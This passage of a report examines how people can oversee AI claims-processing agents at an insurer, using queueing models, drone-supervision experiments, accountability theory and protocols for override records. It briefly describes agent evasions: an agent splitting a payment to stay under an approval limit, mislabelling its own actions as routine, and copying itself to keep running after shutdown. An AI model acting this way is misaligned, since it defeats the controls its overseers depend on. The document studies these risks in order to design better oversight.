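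Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by letting robots run alone. The results were too high because, in practice, people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they did not trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can cope alone from the time a person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out, and the model predicts that the shortfall grows as people misjudge the robot more. If the supervisor checks every 8 minutes on an agent that could run for 20, her limit falls from six agents to three. If she leaves it for 40 minutes, she may appear to manage eleven, but each could spend half that time stuck or doing the wrong thing.

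Switching between agents takes time too. When she returns to the burst-pipe claim after one for storm damage, she has to remind herself which documents were missing and what the agents had already promised. If this adds two minutes to each interaction, the limit drops to four.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

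fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In one study, 12 people supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft (UAVs) in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Including these waits lowered the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The same reductions would cut a supervisor's capacity from six agents to between two and four. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software, but the difference between the two waits suggests that an insurer would gain more from a good alarm than from a faster approval screen.

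Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the supervisor could manage four of the six agents. If the bank connection failed and all four needed her at the same time, she would have little spare capacity, and the last agent would wait 12 minutes.

### When requests arrive at random

A simple model from queueing theory shows what happens near full capacity. It has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average. If *s* is the average review time and *u* is the share of her time that the requests need, the average wait before she opens a request is

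*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

With 12 requests an hour at four minutes each, she is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, so *u* is 0.8 and the average wait is 16 minutes. With 14 requests an hour, the average wait more than triples to 56 minutes, because she has only four spare minutes an hour to catch up after a busy spell.

An insurer could avoid these waits by letting agents proceed when nobody answers. The table's last column shows what happens if agents proceed after ten minutes and the expired request disappears from her list.

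| Requests an hour | Share of her time needed | Average wait if agents must wait | Requests that go ahead unopened if agents proceed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 3 minutes | 6% |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes | 12% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 16% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes | 20% |
| 30 | 200% | Grows without limit | 51% |

If agents must wait, an overloaded supervisor causes delays that customers will complain about. If agents proceed without her answer, her list stays short and the overload is much harder to notice. At 14 requests an hour, almost three actions an hour would take effect before she had opened the requests for them.

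Holding the 4,000-euro payment for 56 minutes costs less than one euro, based on the earlier figure of 20 euros for a day's delay. Urgent requests, such as a plumber's visit, need a quicker route.

The waits depend on the model's assumptions. If every review took exactly four minutes, the waits would be 8 minutes at 12 requests an hour and 28 at 14. Agents in a small team also wait less, because an agent that is waiting cannot send another request. Six agents that each work an average of 20 minutes between requests would wait about six minutes each time, and about four of them would be working at any moment. The table better fits an insurer with hundreds of open claims, where one stalled claim hardly affects the number of new requests.

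### Approval and veto in experiments with several vehicles

Giving the supervisor a veto should save her time, because she has to act only when she objects. Researchers have compared vetoes with requiring approval before the system acts, in simulations where one person supervises several vehicles.

In an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), people used up to four simulated vehicles to look for targets. They controlled the vehicles manually, approved actions that the software proposed, or had a limited time to reject actions that it would otherwise take. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, reports that approval gave the best performance and situational awareness and the most trust. The review counts a follow-up study as further support for approval, but *Operator Scheduling Strategies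 in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that the study found no difference.

In one of the four versions tested in the experiment with 12 people, the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Estimated capacity fell least in this version, by 36%. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the veto version did best on several measures but also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. A score that averaged speed and accuracy could hide such mistakes, and so could an insurer's monthly total of settled claims.

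The American Patriot missile system gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. During the Iraq war it shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link the shootdowns to people's tendency to rely too much on automation, though they also mention poor training and confusing, often incorrect displays. A longer veto period alone might not have prevented the shootdowns.

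Approval has a similar weakness. In another experiment in the review, operators supervised four, six or eight combat aircraft. The proposals they received were usually correct, and they became so used to accepting them that more strikes hit things that were not targets. Together, the experiments give some support to requiring approval for serious actions, but they do not show that approval is always better.

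The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on what "supervise" means. In Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced operators could monitor the condition of up to 15 aircraft but control the missions of only three. In the first monitoring test, five operators each compared readings from five aircraft with a paper checklist, and checking one aircraft took five minutes. When the screen showed all five at once and marked abnormal values, the time fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. But they did not get better at finding the cause of a fault, which had taken 13 minutes on average. In the same way, an alarm could quickly alert the claims supervisor to an unusual payment, but she might still have to work out why it was unusual.

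None of these experiments used language-model agents. An insurer can pause a claims agent more safely than an air force can pause an aircraft, so waiting is less dangerous. But a repair counted twice in a claims file is harder to notice than an aircraft off its route on a map. The insurer should therefore measure its own limit. It could use Olsen and Wood's method on test claims, giving a supervisor more work than she can handle and counting how many claims make progress on average. The test should also include planted errors for her to find, since claims can progress quickly towards the wrong payment.

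### Sorting requests by stakes and reversibility

The easiest way to reduce the queue is to keep unimportant requests out of it. For household claims, the insurer might use these rules:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Read the policy or set a fraud flag | Runs without a request |
| Send an email or query the fraud database | Runs within fixed limits, with an alert if the recipient or content is unusual |
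| Pay up to 1,000 euros to the account on file | Goes out after 30 minutes unless someone vetoes it |
| Pay more than 1,000 euros, or pay into a recently changed account | Waits for approval |

The limit should apply to the total paid on a claim, because an agent could otherwise split 4,000 euros into five payments of 800. Software outside the agents should also categorize each action, because an agent that labels its own actions could label a payment as routine.

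The supervisor still has to decide which of the requests that reach her to handle first. Suppose she receives 12 requests an hour, one of them urgent. If she takes the urgent request ahead of the others, it waits about three and a half minutes on average instead of 16, while the others wait about 17. This works only while urgent requests are rare.

Even three and a half minutes may be too long for a customer who calls at 14:06 about a transfer due at 14:10, so whoever answers the phone should be able to pause the payment and leave the decision to the supervisor.

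### Approving plans and batches

If four decisions on a claim take four minutes each, the supervisor spends 16 minutes on it. Approving one plan for the whole claim might take six minutes. The plan could allow the agents to request documents, query the database and pay the documented loss up to 4,000 euros, minus the excess.

The saving disappears if the agents keep changing the plan. Two revisions at six minutes each bring the total to 18 minutes. Porat and colleagues cite research on groups of uncrewed vehicles in which the software's rapid replanning raised the operator's workload and worsened overall performance. The insurer could let the agents make small changes within the approved limits and require a new approval only for a new recipient, a larger amount or another irreversible action. The supervisor still needs the power to interrupt, because they can't anticipate the landlord's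 insurer when they approve the plan.

Batching similar requests reduces the time lost to switching between types. Suppose the supervisor spends one of the four minutes on each request remembering the rules for that type. Five similar requests would take 16 minutes together instead of 20. At 14 requests an hour, that would cut her workload from 93% to 75% of her time. But if she waits for five requests to arrive, the first will have waited about 17 minutes before she starts. Decision letters can usually wait that long. She may also be tempted to approve a long row of similar requests with one click, so each should still require its own decision.

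### Earned autonomy

An agent with a good record may need fewer reviews. How good the record has to be depends on the size of the payments.

Suppose a reviewer has checked *n* claims and found no errors. The statistical rule used earlier for test claims then puts the rate of errors that she would catch below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If an error costs *L*, her next review prevents an expected loss of at most 3 × *L* / *n*. Reviewing every claim is no longer worthwhile once this is less than *c*, the cost of one review, which means that

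*n* > 3 × *L* / *c*.

At 60 euros an hour, a four-minute review costs 4 euros. The payment agent would need to process 3,000 claims without a detected error before it could pay 4,000 euros without review, but only 300 before it could pay 400 euros. With the record of 500 claims suggested earlier, it could pay up to about 670 euros without review.

The reviewer's skill doesn't appear in the formula, because someone who misses most errors also prevents few losses. A clean record can mean the agent is reliable or the reviews are poor. Before giving the agent more freedom, the insurer should have an expert recheck some approved claims without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

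The agent's record also applies only to the version that earned it and the kind of work it did. A new model or payment tool should restart the count, at least in part, and a record on burst-pipe claims is weak evidence of how the agent will handle fire claims. Even after the agent has earned more freedom, the insurer should review some claims at random. Otherwise the agent's work could get worse for months without anyone noticing, because unreviewed errors would not appear in its record.

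### Scheduling reviewers

The insurer can add reviewers at busy times instead of asking one person to work faster. With 14 requests an hour, a second reviewer who shares the same queue cuts the average wait from 56 minutes to about one minute. If each reviewer has a separate queue with half the requests, the average wait is three and a half minutes, because one reviewer may be idle while the other has a backlog.

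The calculation leaves out the extra reading that a shared queue can create, since each request on the same claim may go to a different reviewer, who has to read the file from the beginning. The insurer could send later requests to the person who already knows the claim and pass any still waiting after, say, five minutes to a colleague. Porat and colleagues found that teams generally did better than one operator with the same number of vehicles, but one operator had an advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped. This supports giving related claims, such as several flats damaged by one leak, to the same reviewer.

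Software should do most of the scheduling. In the experiment by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, people performed worst with the version of the display that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, because they spent their time trying to perfect the schedule for all four aircraft. A claims supervisor with a detailed forecast of her queue might also spend too much time rearranging it.

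### Requests per hour under the three arrangements

Suppose the agents finish ten claims an hour, with 40 actions on each. The supervisor takes half a minute to approve a routine step, as in the earlier calculation, and four minutes to review a finished file or make a larger decision. Under selective intervention, she reviews three payments above 1,000 euros, one alert and one smaller payment chosen at random each hour.

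| Arrangement | Requests an hour | Review time needed | Claims an hour one person can cover while 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | 400 | 200 minutes | About 2 |
| Final review of every claim | 10 | 40 minutes | About 10 |
| Selective intervention | 5 | 20 minutes | About 21 |

Approving every step would take at least four people, or five to keep each of them busy no more than 70% of the time. Selective intervention takes half as long as final review, but most of the smaller payments go out without anyone opening the file. If the insurer also wanted a person to release every finished claim, the supervisor would spend 44 minutes an hour on about 11 requests (ten files and an alert). Earlier intervention would then add only four minutes an hour to final review.

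These figures depend on how many alerts the software raises. If each claim set off one false alarm, the ten alarms would take 40 minutes to handle, the same time as reviewing all the finished files. The insurer should include false alarms in the workload before deciding that a more sensitive monitor is safer.

A hard frost could bring 30 claims an hour. Selective intervention would then produce 15 requests an hour, enough to take up all of the supervisor's time, and the queue would keep growing. Raising the 1,000-euro limit would shorten the queue, but it would also reduce scrutiny when unusual claims may be most common. It would be safer to call in a second reviewer and let agents start new claims only when the reviewers have time to review them. Customers would wait longer for a decision, but no agent would have promised them anything yet. Emergency repairs should be exempt from this delay.

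## Who is accountable when a human could have intervened

Suppose during the frost the insurer pays 4,000 euros for a repair that cost 2,000, because the document agent counted the estimate and the invoice as two bills. The supervisor had until 14:10 to stop the transfer but did not. The insurer bears the loss whoever was at fault. Its managers, its auditor and perhaps a regulator will still want someone to explain the payment, and may want someone to blame.

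### Whether more authority brings more accountability

Supporters of override throughout the task expect it to make such cases easier to settle. A person who can see the agents' work and stop it could have known about the mistake and prevented it, and the system's log will record what she did. If all of this is true, it is fair to ask her to account for the mistake.

A human could have intervened in fewer cases than it seems. Ten claims an hour involve 400 actions, which gives the supervisor nine seconds for each if she looks at them all. Under selective intervention, she opens five requests an hour. Although she could have examined any one of the remaining actions, no one would have had time to examine them all.

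Khan's tests of cancellation showed that the stop button may also fail. A supervisor who cancelled the claim in time did what her job required, even if the system still paid it.

Another weakness of the log is that it records only interventions, and the double-counted bill was paid because nobody intervened. An empty log cannot show whether the supervisor checked the payment and thought it correct, never saw it, or was dealing with another claim.

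The argument does hold in some cases. Suppose a colleague puts the 14:06 call about the landlord's insurer through to the supervisor, her screen shows that she can still cancel the payment, and the button works, but she goes to lunch without cancelling it. She is then accountable in a way she could not be if she had no authority to stop the payment.

### The responsibility gap

Another worry is that nobody will be answerable. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee, so it would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent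 is responsible.

The burst-pipe claim seems to contain such a gap. The developer never saw the two documents, the insurer's test claims did not reveal the error, and the supervisor did not open the file. None of them foresaw this particular mistake, but anyone who uses software to read invoices should expect it to misread some. The insurer could have added a check for two bills from the same plumber. The gap is wider when the kind of harm is new, as when an agent in AISI's cyber test left public messages that later agents found and used.

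A group of agents makes it harder to find out what went wrong. Reid and colleagues distinguish three problems:

- The record is incomplete. The document agent's log is missing, for example, so nobody can tell where the 4,000-euro figure came from.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is unclear. The intake agent shortened "estimate and final bill" to "two bills", the document agent added them, and the fraud agent looked only at the total.
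- No step was decisive. Five agents each send the customer two reasonable questions in one afternoon, and after ten emails she gives up on her claim.

Better logs help with the first two problems. In the third, Reid and colleagues conclude that the harm can be attributed only to the agents as a group. An agent cannot be punished, so a person has to be responsible for the group. The obvious candidate is whoever decided to let five agents write to the same customer.

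### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions a system must meet to remain under the kind of human control that avoids such gaps. They adapted both from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The insurer wants to pay each customer what she is owed, once. A system that pays twice for one repair does not respond to that reason. It also fails to respond to the facts when the news about the landlord's insurer reaches the telephone system but not the agents. Either a right to intervene or a link between the two would help.

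The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept their own moral role in its effects, so a name on an approval form is not enough. A supervisor who was never told that the document agent adds up anything labelled "bill" does not meet this standard. The manager who chose the agent, read its test results and set the 5,000-euro limit may well meet it, even though she never saw the claim.

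By these conditions, a system can be under meaningful human control even if people rarely interrupt it, and having a stop button doesn't prevent a system from failing both conditions. But tracing requires only one suitable person, so the insurer can't use it to divide the blame among the manager, the developer and the supervisor when all three could have done better.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may assign responsibility to a human who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

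One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but a full account also includes the designers who decided when the pilots would get control back, and the years of automation that had given the crew little practice at flying by hand.

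An approval screen can put a claims supervisor in a similar position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who faced 300 proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds over eight hours. It argues that such a reviewer does not satisfy the tracing condition, and that a company relying on her to satisfy it has designed a process that assigns blame instead of providing control. Her approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed. The book recommends correcting the error at its source, in the grounds on which the planning agent acted, rather than asking a human to catch it later.

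Supporters of continuous override can reply that the operators Elish describes lacked control, which continuous override would supply. This holds if the insurer also gives the supervisor time, information and a button that stops the agents. If she gets only the formal right to intervene, she is worse off than under final review, because an investigator can ask why she did nothing at any of 40 steps, not just why she released the file.

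### Green's critique of oversight rules

The rules that require oversight may have a similar effect on whole organisations. Ben Green surveyed 40 policies on government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because agencies and vendors can point to the human instead of answering for the system.

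In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) sees the same assumption in current American policy, where human review is becoming the default safeguard for government AI.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. An insurer could gather such evidence by planting errors and counting how many its supervisors catch. If they caught about 14%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the insurer could not honestly present their approval as a safeguard.

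Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often cannot avoid by going elsewhere, so public review of every insurer's software would be harder to justify. The critique applies equally to final review and continuous override, since both can attach a person's name to a bad system. It supports testing either form of oversight before relying on it.

### Whether she must answer for every action she could have stopped

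The supervisor's right to stop any action does not oblige her to check every action. She acquires a duty when the insurer assigns her a particular check, when a warning reaches her, or when she learns information the agents don't have. The people who decided not to show her the rest of the 400 actions an hour should answer for that decision.

Under final review, the reviewer's duty is easier to state. She has to judge each file, so she is answerable for whatever a careful reader would have found in it. She is not answerable for an email the agents sent before her review, or for an identity check they skipped without leaving a trace in the file. This clarity is an advantage, but final review can also concentrate blame on her, because her signature covers everything in the file, including figures she had no means of checking.

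In either arrangement, blame is fair only if she had the information, the time and the power to prevent the harm. Applied to the burst-pipe claim, this gives different answers:

| What happened | What the supervisor lacked | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| She heard about the landlord's insurer at 14:06 and did nothing | Nothing | The supervisor |
| Someone changed the account number at 14:07, and her screen still showed the old one | Information | Whoever designed the screen, and the insurer that accepted it |
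| Both bills were on the screen, but she had 96 seconds for the file | Time | The managers who set her workload |
| She cancelled at 14:09, and the transfer went out anyway | Power | The developer, and the insurer if it never tested the button |

The word "first" matters in the third row. If the two bills were side by side and plainly for the same repair, she may share the blame even if she had little time. Her decision can be tested against what other competent people do in the same conditions. If most supervisors would have approved the same payment, her approval is better evidence about the conditions she worked in than about her own care.

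A supervisor with the power to intervene must also be free to use it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people who bear responsibility need room for their own judgement as well as exposure to punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have only the exposure. If the insurer reprimands the supervisor whenever she holds up a correct payment, but never mentions the wrong ones she stops, she will learn not to intervene. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who lack the authority to stop or undo the agents' work can approve it but cannot meaningfully intervene.

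### How duties divide between developer, deployer and operator

The developer builds the agents, and the deployer, here the insurer, puts them to work. The supervisor is the operator.

| | What they control | What they owe the others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agents behave, and whether a stop works | Tested stop functions and an honest account of known errors |
| Deployer | Which tasks the agents get, their limits, and the supervisor's workload | Enough staff, training, tests with planted errors, and protection for people who stop the work |
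| Operator | The decisions that reach her | Reasonable care, and a report when she cannot keep up |

European law divides the developer's part again. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model creates two objects of regulation under the AI Act. The company that makes the model has one set of duties, and the provider of the agent system has another if the system is high-risk. The deployer has its own duties, though one organisation can be both provider and deployer. An insurer that builds its claims agents on a bought model would therefore hold two of the three roles. (As household claims are probably not high-risk, few of these duties would apply to the burst pipe.)

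The insurer keeps its duties even when the supervisor is given more authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight under Article 14 as a control the deployer must put in place. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and India's data protection act, the organisation responsible for personal data remains accountable for it. The book presents its view of the reviewer as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer.

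*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) places responsibility entirely on the people who configure the agents and supports strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. The firm could not escape liability by saying that the agent had reasoned its own way to the mistake. Injured customers would have a clear route to compensation, even where Matthias's gap leaves nobody to blame. Holding an employee strictly liable for merely accepting the developer's default settings would be unfair, so the liability should fall on firms, which can insure against it and bargain with their suppliers. Strict liability would not settle whether the supervisor deserved blame, which the insurer would still need to know before deciding whether to retrain her or reduce her workload.

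### What an override record should contain

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for recording how people and agents work together. They use "override" more narrowly than usual, for a case in which a person approves a changed version of an agent's work. If the supervisor had caught the double-counted bill, the record might contain:

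| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent proposed | A payment of 4,000 euros, with a digital fingerprint that exposes later alterations |
| Exact change | 4,000 replaced by 2,000 |
| Result | The corrected payment order |
| Who decided | The supervisor |
| Reason | "The estimate and invoice describe the same repair" |
| Tags | "Double-counted bill" |
| Rules in force | The version of the claims policy she applied |
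| Time | 14:03 |
| Same decision, better expressed? | No, she replaced the decision |

The last field shows whether supervisors mostly reword letters, which means the agents reach the right decisions but express them badly, or mostly change amounts, which means the agents reach the wrong decisions. An ordinary log of edits would look the same in both cases.

CHAP uses separate commands to record pauses, cancellations and reversals. A reversal adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place, so nobody can hide a mistake by undoing it. The software should also save each change to a task and its log entry together, so that neither exists without the other.

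Shahid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented car insurance claim. The caller mentions that the collision happened on the way to her mother's funeral. The agent marks her as vulnerable, which sends the case to a senior handler within four hours. The handler corrects the settlement and applies the firm's policy for vulnerable customers. When the regulator visits a year later, the firm can show when the warning appeared, who acted on it and why. This record protects the handler as well as the firm, whereas in a moral crumple zone the handler would take the blame.

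Another of their invented cases is less reassuring. A partner in a law firm corrects a contract that a junior colleague approved and tags the change as the junior's failure to escalate. The record shows that the partner blamed the junior, but it may not show that nobody had told the junior about the client's special terms. People named in such a record should be able to add their own account.

Failures to act are harder to record. CHAP distinguishes someone who declines to decide from someone who doesn't answer, so the record shows when a request was ignored. But if an action never generated a request, there is no evidence of what the supervisor knew. The insurer should therefore also log which alerts reached her, what her screen showed and how many other requests were waiting. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* adds that the surrounding software should record this information as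 events happen, because agents' later explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

Even a complete record cannot show that the supervisor paid attention. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent a person from approving something without reading it. The protocol is still a draft, and they call for pilots and comparative studies. They have not settled how to reconcile a log that nobody may alter with a customer's right to have personal data erased. For now, they recommend keeping sensitive material elsewhere and storing only a reference to it in the log.

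### A human signature for binding acts

*Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas et al., 2026) describes a protocol for licensing new nuclear reactors in the United States that combines continuous oversight with a few fixed points of personal responsibility. The applicant's agents exchange messages with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's agents, and every message enters a shared record that neither side can secretly revise.

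Authorised people can watch this record live and intervene in any task at any point. In addition, no legally binding act takes effect without the cryptographic signature of a named person. One such act is a formal request for more information, which starts a deadline for the company:

1. The Commission's agent drafts the request, which the system marks as a draft.
2. The task stops, and the agent sends a summary of the proposed action to the responsible official.
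3. If the official signs, the request goes out. If the official refuses, the task ends and the record keeps the reason.

Routine work, such as checking a document's format, needs no signature, so the official is personally accountable for the request but not for the hundreds of minor steps behind it. The insurer could do the same by requiring the supervisor's signature on payments above 1,000 euros and on letters that reject a claim. The managers would be accountable for the rules that cover everything else.

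A signature proves that someone agreed to an act, but they may not have understood it. Here, the official relies on a summary written by an agent. Dave and colleagues warn that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination". They therefore require every binding entry drafted by an agent to cite its sources, and leave unsourced claims for a person to write.

They demonstrated the protocol with a working pilot and estimate that it could cut a review from 42 months to 15. Unless the Commission assigned more officials to sign, the same people would have to make these decisions in little more than a third of the time. The estimate doesn't cover how well those officials would judge under that pressure.

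### Who can stop which agent

In the nuclear protocol, neither side can read the other's private files or sign on its behalf. The same limit applies whenever agents from several organisations work together. Reid and colleagues sort such arrangements into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Burst-pipe example | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
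| One governing organisation | The insurer runs all five agents | The insurer can stop every agent |
| Shared rules | A repair firm's agents join under a contract | Each company stops its own, and a shared platform may suspend either if the rules allow it |
| Open environment | The insurer's agent deals with an unknown supplier's agent online | Each owner stops its own, and nobody has authority over them all |

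Within one organisation, authority and accountability can match if, as Reid and colleagues recommend, each agent has its own identity and a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

The insurer can leave this tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues describe the tier as the deploying organisation's choice, but they also point out that a customer may use her own agent. If her agent fills in the claim form and answers the document agent's questions, the insurer no longer governs every agent involved. Its supervisor can stop the insurer's side of the conversation but cannot find out why the customer's agent gave a particular answer.

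Under shared rules, a human's authority to override an agent often ends when one company makes a commitment to another. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to 20,000 dollars on servers. Partway through the negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been 10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than 10,000. The seller has done nothing wrong, and the buyer can only turn to the marketplace's dispute process. The manager corrected the limit in time, but her company's software did not apply the correction.

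Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period, during which either company can withdraw before a transaction becomes final. This moves the commit point later and gives both supervisors a chance to intervene, although the seller has to keep the servers in stock while it waits. They also want both companies to keep signed logs that investigators can combine. A signature shows only that the company vouched for the entry, which may still be false.

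In an open environment, an organisation may not know whom to contact. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An agent might also copy itself and keep running after its owner thinks it has been shut down. Reid and colleagues treat this as a possible danger, not an established pattern. If it happened, the copies' actions could still be attributed to the organisation that first deployed the agent, even though nobody there was still supervising them.

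That would leave the organisation accountable for agents it could not stop. But unlike an overloaded supervisor, it chose to send them into an environment with no common authority, so it should answer for that choice and for the limits it set beforehand on spending, tools and the number of agents. A public authority that could halt agents on every platform would partly solve this problem, but none exists. It is also unclear what legal protection someone would have for ordering a halt that interrupted legitimate business.

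### Conflicting orders

The insurer's staff can agree in advance whose decision counts. CHAP supports several rules, such as requiring one approval, everyone's approval, a quorum or a weighted vote, with or without a veto. Any supervisor who vetoes a payment should have to give a reason, so that the record shows who delayed the customer's money.

No manager at one company outranks a manager at another. Suppose the insurer orders a stop because the landlord's insurer has already paid, while the repair firm tells its agent to keep the plumber's appointment. The insurer can stop its payment, and the firm can decide whether to send the plumber, but neither should be able to give orders to the other's agent. If they have to act together, such as to book a repair that one carries out and the other pays for, both should agree before the booking becomes binding.

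An agent also has to distinguish an order from a request. If the customer's agent asks the payment agent to use a new account, the payment agent should treat the message as a request and check it against the insurer's own rules.

Some conflicts arise only because the companies use a word differently. The insurer may "authorise" a repair, meaning that the repair firm can inspect and quote, while the firm takes it to mean that work can begin. Each supervisor could then approve the same message in good faith and be surprised by the result. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on the meaning of such words beforehand, and having both agents confirm the terms of a transaction before it becomes binding.

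The contract should also specify who pays for a mistaken stop. If the insurer cancels a visit needlessly and the plumber loses 150 euros, the repair firm can reasonably ask the insurer to cover the loss. The insurer should not charge the supervisor, because the next time she has doubts about a 4,000-euro payment, she might let it go through.
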